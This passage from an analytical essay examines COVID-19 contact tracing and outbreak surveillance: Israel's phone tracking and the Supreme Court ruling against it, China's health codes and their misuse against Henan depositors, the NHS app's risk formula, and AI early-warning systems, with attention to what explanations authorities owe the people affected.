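The real figures may not be related in this way, since they come from different stages of the programme. Other published figures have clearer denominators. *Digital Contact Tracing and the Coronavirus* (Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, 2020) reports that the ministry admitted misidentifying more than 12,000 of 70,949 people. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission* found that the ministry accepted 62 per cent of objections to isolation orders in July and August 2020, rejected 13 per cent, and closed the rest for other reasons.

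| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | False positives in the first month | Not stated |
| 16–20% | People the ministry admitted misidentifying | 70,949 people ordered to isolate in July 2020 |
| About 40% | Messages found unjustified | Messages examined, number not stated |
| 62% | Objections the ministry accepted | All objections from 1 July to 26 August 2020 |
| 3.5% | People who later tested positive | 499,577 contacts traced by 3 August 2020 |

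The last figure, from the comptroller's audit of the Shin Bet, means that for every contact who tested positive, the programme confined about 27 who did not. This is not an error rate, since an order can be correct even if the person stays healthy.

The comptroller found that interviewing patients worked much better, with about 24 per cent of the contacts they named later testing positive. But patients often named only their families, who are especially likely to catch the disease, so the difference is partly due to whom each method found. Health ministry figures in the Deccan Herald also suggest a much lower rate for ordinary contact tracing over a longer period, at 7 per cent, or 63,000 infections among some 900,000 people.

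The total number of mistakes is just as uncertain. All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* quotes Supreme Court Justice Isaac Amit as saying that the tracking had wrongly sent almost 400,000 people into quarantine. Shwartz Altshuler's estimate, in the Deccan Herald, was at least 100,000. If there were about a million orders, Amit's number would be 40 per cent of them. The 40 per cent figure might then refer to all orders rather than appeals, and it would contradict the 5 per cent as an error rate for the whole programme. After a year of tracking, the public still couldn't tell which figures were right.

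### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 1 March 2021, six of the seven judges who heard the case restricted the tracking, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, a summary by Israel's mission in Geneva. They let the law stand but objected to how the government had used it. The law allowed the government to authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time, if the tracking was necessary and had no suitable alternative. Verfassungsblog describes the renewals of these authorisations as effectively automatic.

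The court held that it was unreasonable and disproportionate for the government to keep authorising the tracking. Its president, Esther Hayut, wrote that the government had no clear criteria for using the Shin Bet and had failed to consider that it now had more human contact tracers, that it could offer a civilian tracking tool, and that Israelis were getting vaccinated. Other judges added that the Tool was inaccurate, sometimes matching people on different floors of the same building, and that the government had made little effort to develop alternatives. NPR's *Israel's Supreme Court Ends Spy Agency Cellphone Tracking Of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) reports that the court also feared the surveillance could become permanent.

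From 14 March, the government could use the Tool only for patients who didn't cooperate with contact tracers. Parliament then ended the tracking altogether, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking* (2021).

The deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, called the ruling "a crime against the health of Israeli citizens" and said that the tracking had saved 500 lives, CTV News reported. Justice Amit had estimated that if each wrongly isolated person took three days to get released, the economy had lost 1.2 million working days. If both figures are right, Israel lost 2,400 working days to mistaken isolation orders for each life saved. Many people would accept that trade-off. The government could have openly defended the programme in these terms, but it would have needed reliable figures for both the lives saved and the working days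 lost.

The judges pressed the state for this kind of defence. At a hearing in January, Justice Neal Hendel asked how far daily infections would have to fall before the state would agree to limit the tracking, and got no answer, according to The Jerusalem Post. The ruling was therefore partly about the state's failure to give reasons for continuing the programme. The main objections concerned privacy and proportionality. People like Sapir couldn't learn where they had met a patient, but that wasn't why the court ruled against the tracking.

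### China's health codes

Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz describe how China's app calculated a person's code from the people she had met, the places she had visited and her symptoms. Phone companies already passed their customers' locations to the authorities. The code determined who could move around in public and who had to stay home.

The New York Times reported in March 2020 on the color-code system in Hangzhou, one of the first cities to use it. People with a green code could move freely. A yellow code could mean a week at home, and a red code meant two weeks of quarantine. Neither the company that helped build the system nor the officials in charge had explained in detail how it classified people, and some of the people it confined did not know why.

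Even the Israeli message was easier to contest than a red code. It said that the recipient had been near a patient at a certain time, which she could deny. Someone who gets a red code first has to guess what the authorities think she did, because the code includes no statement of what happened.

### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022, several small banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors from around the country planned to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in June to demand their money back. Many saw their health codes turn red when they scanned a QR code for a location in the city. A red code barred them from public transport and public buildings, and could lead to quarantine.

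After an outcry, Zhengzhou's discipline commission, which investigates officials, announced that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Only 446 had scanned the QR code in Zhengzhou, while the other 871 had scanned a copy sent to them outside the city. The commission found that local officials had ordered the red codes without authorisation, and it punished five of them. The most senior, Feng Xianbin, lost his posts.

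The officials used their power to issue red codes, which was meant for controlling a disease, to stop people from complaining about a bank. Explaining the codes wouldn't have made them legitimate, but the lack of explanation helped the officials hide what they were doing, because a red code looks the same whatever the reason for it.

Testing the algorithm's accuracy wouldn't have revealed the abuse either. Officials had chosen the colour in these cases, and the software might have classified everyone else perfectly. Anyone who wants to replace explanations with accuracy tests therefore also needs a way to detect when officials have overridden the system.

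The depositors worked out what was happening because there were many of them, already in touch about their savings, and they could see that customers of the same banks kept getting red codes. One person whom an official disliked would have seen no such pattern. The Israeli contractor's former partner was in that position, and had to appeal repeatedly before anyone became suspicious.

A duty to give specific reasons doesn't prevent abuse, but it makes officials leave evidence. If the app had been required to name the date and place of each risky contact, the officials in Zhengzhou would have had to invent 1,317 contacts. They could have done so, but a depositor who had spent the named day at work in another province could have proved that hers was false.

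### How long an emergency excuses silence

O'Connell and colleagues cite the Siracusa Principles, which set conditions for restricting rights to protect public health. A restriction must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and not be arbitrary, discriminatory or disruptive to democratic processes. Zhengzhou's red codes did not meet these conditions, and no emergency could excuse them. Israel's tracking did serve a legitimate aim, so its government had a serious argument that speed mattered more than explanations.

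Contact tracing by interview was slow. Israel's State Comptroller examined 76 investigations from the Jerusalem district in June and July 2020, and about 64 per cent had begun four days or more after the patient's positive test. The whole process was supposed to take one or two days. The longer Hebrew version of the audit (State Comptroller of Israel, 2020) adds that patients named only three to five contacts on average. The head of the army unit that helped with tracing thought about 20 was reasonable, and he suspected that some patients were sparing their friends from isolation.

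Interviews and phone data also found mostly different people, with only about 7 per cent of known contacts appearing in both. If the ministry had waited for a person to confirm each match, it would have reached many contacts too late or not at all. This is a good reason to send an order before anyone has reviewed the evidence.

But it excuses the ministry only from giving reasons that take time to prepare. When the Shin Bet could determine the hour and place of a contact, it sent them to the ministry with the person's name, and a computer could have copied the hour and place into the message. Sapir's order arrived a week after the supposed contact, and adding the words "on the beach" wouldn't have delayed it noticeably.

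Privacy is a better reason for withholding the place, and unlike the need for speed, it doesn't disappear after a few days. South Korea sent out such detailed accounts of patients' movements that people could fairly easily identify the patients, according to Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz. A message that named the flat next door would have the same effect. But the Israeli ministry's procedure let it publish the public places where people had been exposed, as long as it took care not to identify the patient. So if the ministry was willing to put a beach on a public map, it could also have told Sapir about that beach.

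So the message should normally give the date, the hour and the kind of place, and say that the order is based on phone data. If the ministry doesn't know the place, it should say so, so that the person also knows how weak the evidence is. She should be able to reach an official within a day who can see the match and cancel the order. The ministry accepted this deadline in its own procedure, and the deadline is reasonable because the isolation period is only 14 days.

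A stricter rule would cancel any order if the ministry misses the deadline for deciding an appeal. This would protect people from delays, but hotlines are most likely to fail when infections peak, and the rule would then release many infected people. Paying people for each day that the decision is late seems better, because it would give the ministry a reason to hire enough staff while keeping the orders in force.

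The ministry needs more time to justify the programme as a whole. In March 2020 it couldn't have known how many of its orders would be wrong. After a few 21-day periods, it could have tested a random sample of people under orders, reviewed some orders that nobody had appealed, and published the results. It could also have said what would lead it to end the programme. By the third or fourth renewal, lack of time no longer explains a government's failure to do this.

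By January 2021 the excuse was much weaker. All Israel News reports that the tracking identified only 9 per cent of patients, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in July. In December, according to The Jerusalem Post, a committee of ministers had promised to track only patients who didn't cooperate, but the government hadn't done so. An order that was excusable in the first weeks of the pandemic could therefore be unjustified ten months later, even with the same wording.

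An emergency doesn't excuse a failure to keep records, though. Lazar's publicity requirement allows disclosure to be delayed, but only if there is still something to disclose. If nobody records why the system flagged a person, or which official changed her code, no later inquiry can find out. The ministry needs to delete people's location data eventually, but it can keep a record of each decision until the deadline for challenging it has passed.

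### Appeals without the evidence

The Israeli ministry accepted 62 per cent of objections, so its appeals process was clearly genuine. Many people got out of isolation without ever seeing the evidence against them. But they succeeded largely because an official believed their account, which is risky to depend on. The leader of a religious congregation told All Israel News that he was wrongly sent into quarantine four times, including over periods when he was at home alone. The ministry rejected his appeals.

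He could hardly prove that he had been alone. If the ministry had told him that the contact took place in his own building, he might have suggested how the mistake happened, for example that the patient lived upstairs, instead of just insisting that the alert was wrong. An official could have checked this against the patient's address without telling him whether he was right.

The facts people need to challenge an isolation order depend on the mistake. The woman whose sister borrowed her phone needs to know the hour of the supposed encounter. Someone matched with a patient through a wall needs to know where it took place, and Mizrahi needed to know how long the ministry thought her encounter had lasted. If the ministry withholds all of these facts, people can still appeal, but they can say little except that they don't remember meeting anyone who was ill.

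## Automated alerts that advise people or warn health officials

Israel's health ministry often knew the hour and place of a person's contact with someone infected, and chose how much of this to tell the person. The National Health Service (NHS) app in England and Wales also alerted people to contacts, but officials could not look up the details because the app never collected them. The app's alerts were only advice, so people who doubted them could legally ignore them. Health officials also receive automated warnings about outbreaks rather than individuals, and might close schools in response.

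### How the NHS COVID-19 app worked

The app went live in September 2020, using a system that Google and Apple had built for their phones. Each phone broadcast a random ID over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stored the IDs of other phones nearby. If a user tested positive and agreed to warn others, the app shared her recent IDs, and any phone that had stored one of them calculated its owner's risk.

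According to the NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020), phones estimated distance from signal strength, which they measured about every three and a half minutes. The estimate was rough because signal strength also depends on the surroundings and on where people carry their phones.

Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, explain how the app turned these measurements into a score. It divided each contact into periods of up to 30 minutes and scored each period separately. If 15 minutes at two metres from a patient of standard infectiousness counts as 1, the score for a period is:

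(minutes / 15) × (2 / distance in metres)² × infectiousness

Any distance under one metre counts as one metre. Infectiousness is 1 by default, 2.5 around the time the patient's symptoms began, and 0 on days when the patient was unlikely to infect anyone. In 2021 the app sent an alert if any period scored above 1.11.

| Contact | Standard infectiousness | High infectiousness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes at 2 metres | 1.00, no alert | 2.50, alert |
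| 5 minutes at 1 metre | 1.33, alert | 3.33, alert |
| 30 minutes at 3 metres | 0.89, no alert | 2.22, alert |

Anyone could check this rule and object to it. For example, two hours at three metres from a patient of standard infectiousness would not trigger an alert, because each half hour scores only 0.89. The version the NHS published in October 2020 added up a day's encounters with the same patient, which would have totalled about 3.6.

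The threshold was a policy choice, and officials announced when they changed it. In October 2020 they lowered it from 900 to 120, on the scale the app then used, and said they expected more people to isolate as a result, according to a UK government page from 2020 about the app's technology. The new settings produced 2.9 times as many alerts per patient (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, 2023).

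The alert read, "You need to self-isolate." In the app, users could look up the date of the contact, but not the hour, the place or the patient's name.

### Facts that nobody had

These details were missing because the designers wanted to protect privacy. The app didn't track location, and neither the NHS nor the government could use its random IDs to find out whom someone had spent time with, according to the UK Health Security Agency's privacy notice, *NHS COVID-19 app*. When a phone sent an alert, it also sent anonymous data about the contact to a central server. Ferretti and colleagues note that this data revealed nothing about the patient except whether their infectiousness was standard or high.

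The government had first planned a different design, and an infographic by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares the two. Under the first plan, patients could have uploaded the time and distance of their encounters to a central database, which would have calculated the risks and sent the alerts. An official answering a complaint might then have been able to check how long a contact had lasted. But a government with such a database could also start to work out who meets whom.

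Nobody, even inside the NHS, could find out which encounter had triggered a particular alert. This opacity did not come from secrecy or complexity, because the NHS had published the rule and people could apply it with a calculator.

Some remedies for secrecy are useless here because officials can't brief a trusted committee on facts they don't have, and a court can't order them to disclose those facts. But the lack of data also protected people from officials. Officials in Zhengzhou could turn particular depositors' health codes red, whereas British officials couldn't have singled out a user of the app this way because they didn't know which phone was hers.

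The phone had estimated how long the contact lasted and how close it was, and it could have shown this to its owner without telling the government anything. Privacy from the government therefore doesn't explain why the alert left these details out. However, such details could identify the patient to the user. If a user spent three hours with only one person on Tuesday, an alert about a three-hour contact on Tuesday identifies the patient. For someone who met only one person that day, the date is enough. A rough duration, such as "less than an hour", would have been a reasonable compromise.

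### What the alerts achieved

Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app's seven million alerts prevented about a million infections and 9,600 deaths in its first year. They multiplied the number of alerts by the share of recipients who were infected, the part of the infectious period still to come, the amount by which people reduced their contacts, and the number of further infections each infected person would have led to. They had little data on the reduction in contacts, so they assumed it was 60 per cent before the Delta variant arrived in 2021 and 40 per cent afterwards. Other plausible assumptions give between 4,600 and 13,000 deaths prevented.

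According to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, an earlier study of the app's first three months estimated that the app prevented 284,000 infections based on a model like this one, or 594,000 based on a comparison of neighbouring areas. The exact effect is uncertain, but both methods found a large one.

Similar apps didn't always work as well. By the end of 2021, people had downloaded Italy's Immuni app 19 million times, but it had identified less than 1 per cent of the country's cases, according to *“Immuni” and the National Health System*. A government that asks people to act on alerts therefore needs evidence of how well its own app works.

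Most people who received an alert from the NHS app appear not to have been infected. In late 2020, between 5 and 7 per cent of them reported a positive test. Among the seven million contacts that Ferretti and colleagues studied, from April 2021 to February 2022, the figure was about 3.4 per cent, close to the 3.5 per cent under Israel's phone tracking. These are minimum figures, since many infected people didn't take a test or didn't report the result. Official estimates put infections in the general population at 1.5 to 3 times the number of reported cases. If infections among people with alerts were undercounted to the same degree, a reported rate of 6 per cent would mean that 9 to 18 per cent were infected.

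The alerts were still informative. Kendall and colleagues found that people who received an alert were always at least twice as likely to report a positive test as a random adult was to test positive. In May 2021, they were 26 times as likely.

The data also suggests that the threshold was too low. The probability of a reported infection rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each hour of contact, at least for the first few hours. Half of all contacts lasted less than about 40 minutes, but 82 per cent of the contacts that led to infection lasted more than an hour. A threshold of one hour would have spared more than half of the recipients an alert while keeping over 80 per cent of the benefit. Ferretti and colleagues published this in December 2023, eight months after the app had closed. They think that, with preparation, researchers could do such an analysis within weeks in a future epidemic.

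### What a small risk gives one person reason to do

The app told people to isolate whether they had spent half an hour or three hours near a patient. On these figures, the chance that someone caught the virus there and would report it was roughly half a per cent after half an hour and about 3 per cent after three hours.

The main reason for her to stay at home is to protect other people, because isolating won't cure an infection she already has. That reason applies even if she is probably healthy, just as drivers have reason to slow down outside a school even though a child almost certainly won't run into the road. But slowing down takes a few seconds and isolating takes days, so the size of the risk matters much more to the woman than to the driver.

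Under assumptions about how people responded, the first-year estimates imply that one death was prevented for every 730 alerts. Many people would accept several days at home for a 1-in-730 chance of saving a life, but someone who would lose her job or who looks after a disabled parent might reasonably decide not to.

This average also covers a period in which the risk of death fell sharply. Kendall and colleagues estimated that 1.9 per cent of reported cases ended in death during the Alpha wave and 0.2 per cent during the Delta wave, after many people had been vaccinated. Other things being equal, an alert in the summer of 2021 gave people a much weaker reason to isolate than one the previous winter. From August 2021, the government advised fully vaccinated users to take a test instead of isolating.

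Ferretti and colleagues propose a milder "amber" alert for people at intermediate risk. In their illustrative model, combining such alerts with tests cut social and economic costs by 30 to 50 per cent, with a similar effect on the epidemic. The amber alerts would also have given people better reasons for the advice, because its strength would have reflected their own risk.

### Advice that people take for an order

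Advice, unlike an order in Raz's sense, leaves people to weigh all their reasons themselves. This suits a Bluetooth app, because its users often know things the app didn't record, such as whether they were outdoors or how well ventilated a room was. If the woman's sister had her phone on Tuesday, the woman can look up the date, see that the alert is wrong and go to work without having to appeal, because the decision is hers.

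A body doesn't need a right to rule to give advice, but a health service that advises millions of people to stay at home has power over them in Lazar's broad sense. Its advice therefore needs some legitimacy, though less than an order would. The service must keep to its legal powers over people's data and be honest about the evidence. It must also make clear that people may refuse, since otherwise they will treat its advice as an order.

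The British government did badly on this last point. Regulations from September 2020 legally required people to isolate if NHS Test and Trace, the contact-tracing service, notified them. Fines started at £1,000 and rose to £10,000 for repeat offenders, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The duty did not cover alerts from the contact-tracing app, but the Bingham Centre's *The Contact Tracing Self-Isolation Regime in England* found that the government consistently suggested it did. Philpott (2021), in *Covid law v Covid myth*, notes that "need" in the app's alert could be read as a suggestion, as in "you need a drink", but that the government clearly meant it as a command.

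In July 2021 a business minister, Paul Scully, called the app an "advisory tool" and left the decision to individuals and employers. According to The Independent's *Pingdemic*, the prime minister's office responded that it was crucial for people to isolate when the app told them to. The two statements are compatible, since advice can be important without being compulsory, but people who heard both could easily have been confused about the law.

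Employers could also make the advice compulsory. Government guidance said that workers who received an alert should not come to work, and most employers were setting out their expectations in a policy, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Employers guide to the NHS test and trace app*. If a policy bars everyone with an alert from the workplace, an employee can't ignore a mistaken one. Her employer knows even less about the contact than she does, and neither can get the record. A fair policy would therefore let her return after a negative test, or at least pay her while she stays at home.

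Officials might fear that fewer people would isolate if they knew they had a choice. *Using Venn Diagrams to Evaluate Digital Contact Tracing* reports a small Swiss survey in which about 48 per cent of users who had received an alert said they went into quarantine. But if the alerts work only because people mistake them for orders, the government is coercing people without a legal basis. It could ask parliament to make the alerts binding, but people would then need a way to appeal, and the app's design leaves an appeal body almost nothing to examine. This is a good reason to keep the alerts advisory.

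### How outbreak warnings work

An outbreak warning system looks for signs that a disease is spreading before laboratories confirm it. These signs can include a rise in patients with fever at a clinic, web searches for symptoms, and traces of a virus in wastewater from people who haven't seen a doctor. Data on people's movements helps predict where the disease will spread next. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* (Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie, 2025) reviewed 67 studies and found benefits such as earlier detection, but also persistent problems with data quality and with models that nobody can interpret.

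Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in *An Open-Source Data Driven Hybrid Modeling System for Infectious Disease Surveillance*. It combines official bulletins, web searches, social media, movement data, weather and pathogen genomes, but not wastewater or confidential hospital records. The researchers tested it on COVID-19 and on a tick-borne virus in China.

One part of the system compares each count with what is normal for the season. It keeps a running total of the excess:

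new total = old total + this week's excess − a fixed allowance

If the total would fall below zero, the system resets it to zero. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the system raises an alarm when the total exceeds 3. Excesses of 1.5, 2 and 1.8 in successive weeks give totals of 1, 2.5 and 3.8, so the alarm comes in the third week, although no single week's excess would have triggered it alone.

Other parts simulate how the disease spreads or use neural networks to predict the number of cases. A final formula combines their results, giving more weight to the parts that have performed better. Anyone can follow the running total, but the neural networks are much harder to interpret.

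The researchers chose an alert threshold at which at least 70 per cent of alerts would be right. The results were:

| | Outbreak confirmed | No outbreak confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 9 |
| No alert | 6 | Not stated |

The system detected 30 of 36 outbreaks (a sensitivity of 83.3 per cent). Of its 39 alerts, 30 were correct (a positive predictive value of 76.9 per cent) and nine were false. The median warning came 9.3 days before official confirmation.

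Adam, Osmaan and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, a review of the ethics of AI in disease surveillance, and warn against assuming that they apply elsewhere. With only 39 alerts, the true share of false ones could plausibly be between 13 and 38 per cent. The test also seems to have relied largely on past data, and Adam and colleagues note that systems often do worse in real use.

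The share of alerts that are false also depends on how common outbreaks are. Suppose another region has 12 outbreaks instead of 36, and the system detects 10 of them but still raises 9 false alarms. Nearly half of its alerts would then be false, even though it detects the same proportion of outbreaks.

### What officials owe the public before they act

If an official is considering closing schools after such an alert, knowing what triggered it could help her staff judge it. If it came mainly from a rise in searches for "fever" the day after a television programme about flu, they would have good reason to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that news coverage can distort their web data. A feature attribution might show that the searches drove the alert, without fully explaining the model.

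The official can use the system's track record to judge how far to trust its alerts in general, but not whether this alert is one of the 23 in 100 that are false. The record also doesn't show that closing schools would help. The researchers counted an alert as correct if officials confirmed a cluster of cases within the next 14 days, and many clusters don't justify closing a school.

Independent confirmation is therefore the most important of the three. Adam and colleagues regard early signals as reasons to investigate, not as substitutes for verification. China's older national warning system worked this way, according to *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems*. It texted county health staff, who checked the signal and investigated on the ground before confirming an outbreak.

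A second check can make alerts much more reliable. Suppose officials test patients at local clinics, and the tests confirm 80 per cent of real outbreaks and wrongly confirm 10 per cent of false alarms. Out of 100 alerts, they would confirm about 62 real outbreaks and 2 false ones, so about 97 per cent of the confirmed alerts would be right. But they would also fail to confirm 15 real outbreaks. The check must also use different evidence from the alert. Social media posts are a poor way to confirm a rise in web searches, because the same news story can cause both.

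Waiting for official confirmation would defeat the purpose of an early warning, but officials may still have time to test patients before they act. If the warning comes nine days before the official confirmation and testing takes two, they have a week left. Earlier warnings therefore weaken the case for acting without checking. Some warnings come much later, and officials may then have to close schools for a few days while they wait for the test results.

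How much confirmation health officials need depends on what they plan to do. An unconfirmed alert is enough to justify testing more patients or moving supplies. In Shanghai, officials used seasonal flu forecasts to help distribute vaccines and prepare staff and equipment, according to City News Service's *Shanghai builds a multi-domain monitoring network for epidemic prevention*. A false alarm in a case like this would waste some money. Closing schools or restricting travel burdens people who can't refuse, so officials should have other evidence first, unless waiting would clearly be more dangerous.

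She owes her explanation to the public as a whole. Unlike the woman with the isolation order, a parent usually can't expose a mistake by pointing to a fact about her own family. Parents need to know what the warning was, how often such warnings are wrong, what other evidence supports it, why closing schools is better than a milder measure, and when the schools will reopen. Adam and colleagues similarly ask for openness about a model's purpose, data, limits and performance for different groups, and about the basis for human decisions, but they don't require officials to explain every calculation.

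How well a system performs for different groups matters because the data doesn't cover everyone equally. Zhang and colleagues note that movement data from smartphones may underrepresent old people. A system with a good overall record could still miss outbreaks among old people, who are the most likely to die.

Officials should also publish what happened after each alert, though the results can be hard to interpret. If they close schools and no outbreak follows, either the alert was false or the closure worked. They can tell which only if they keep testing for the disease during the closure, and without those tests they could count every false alarm as a success.
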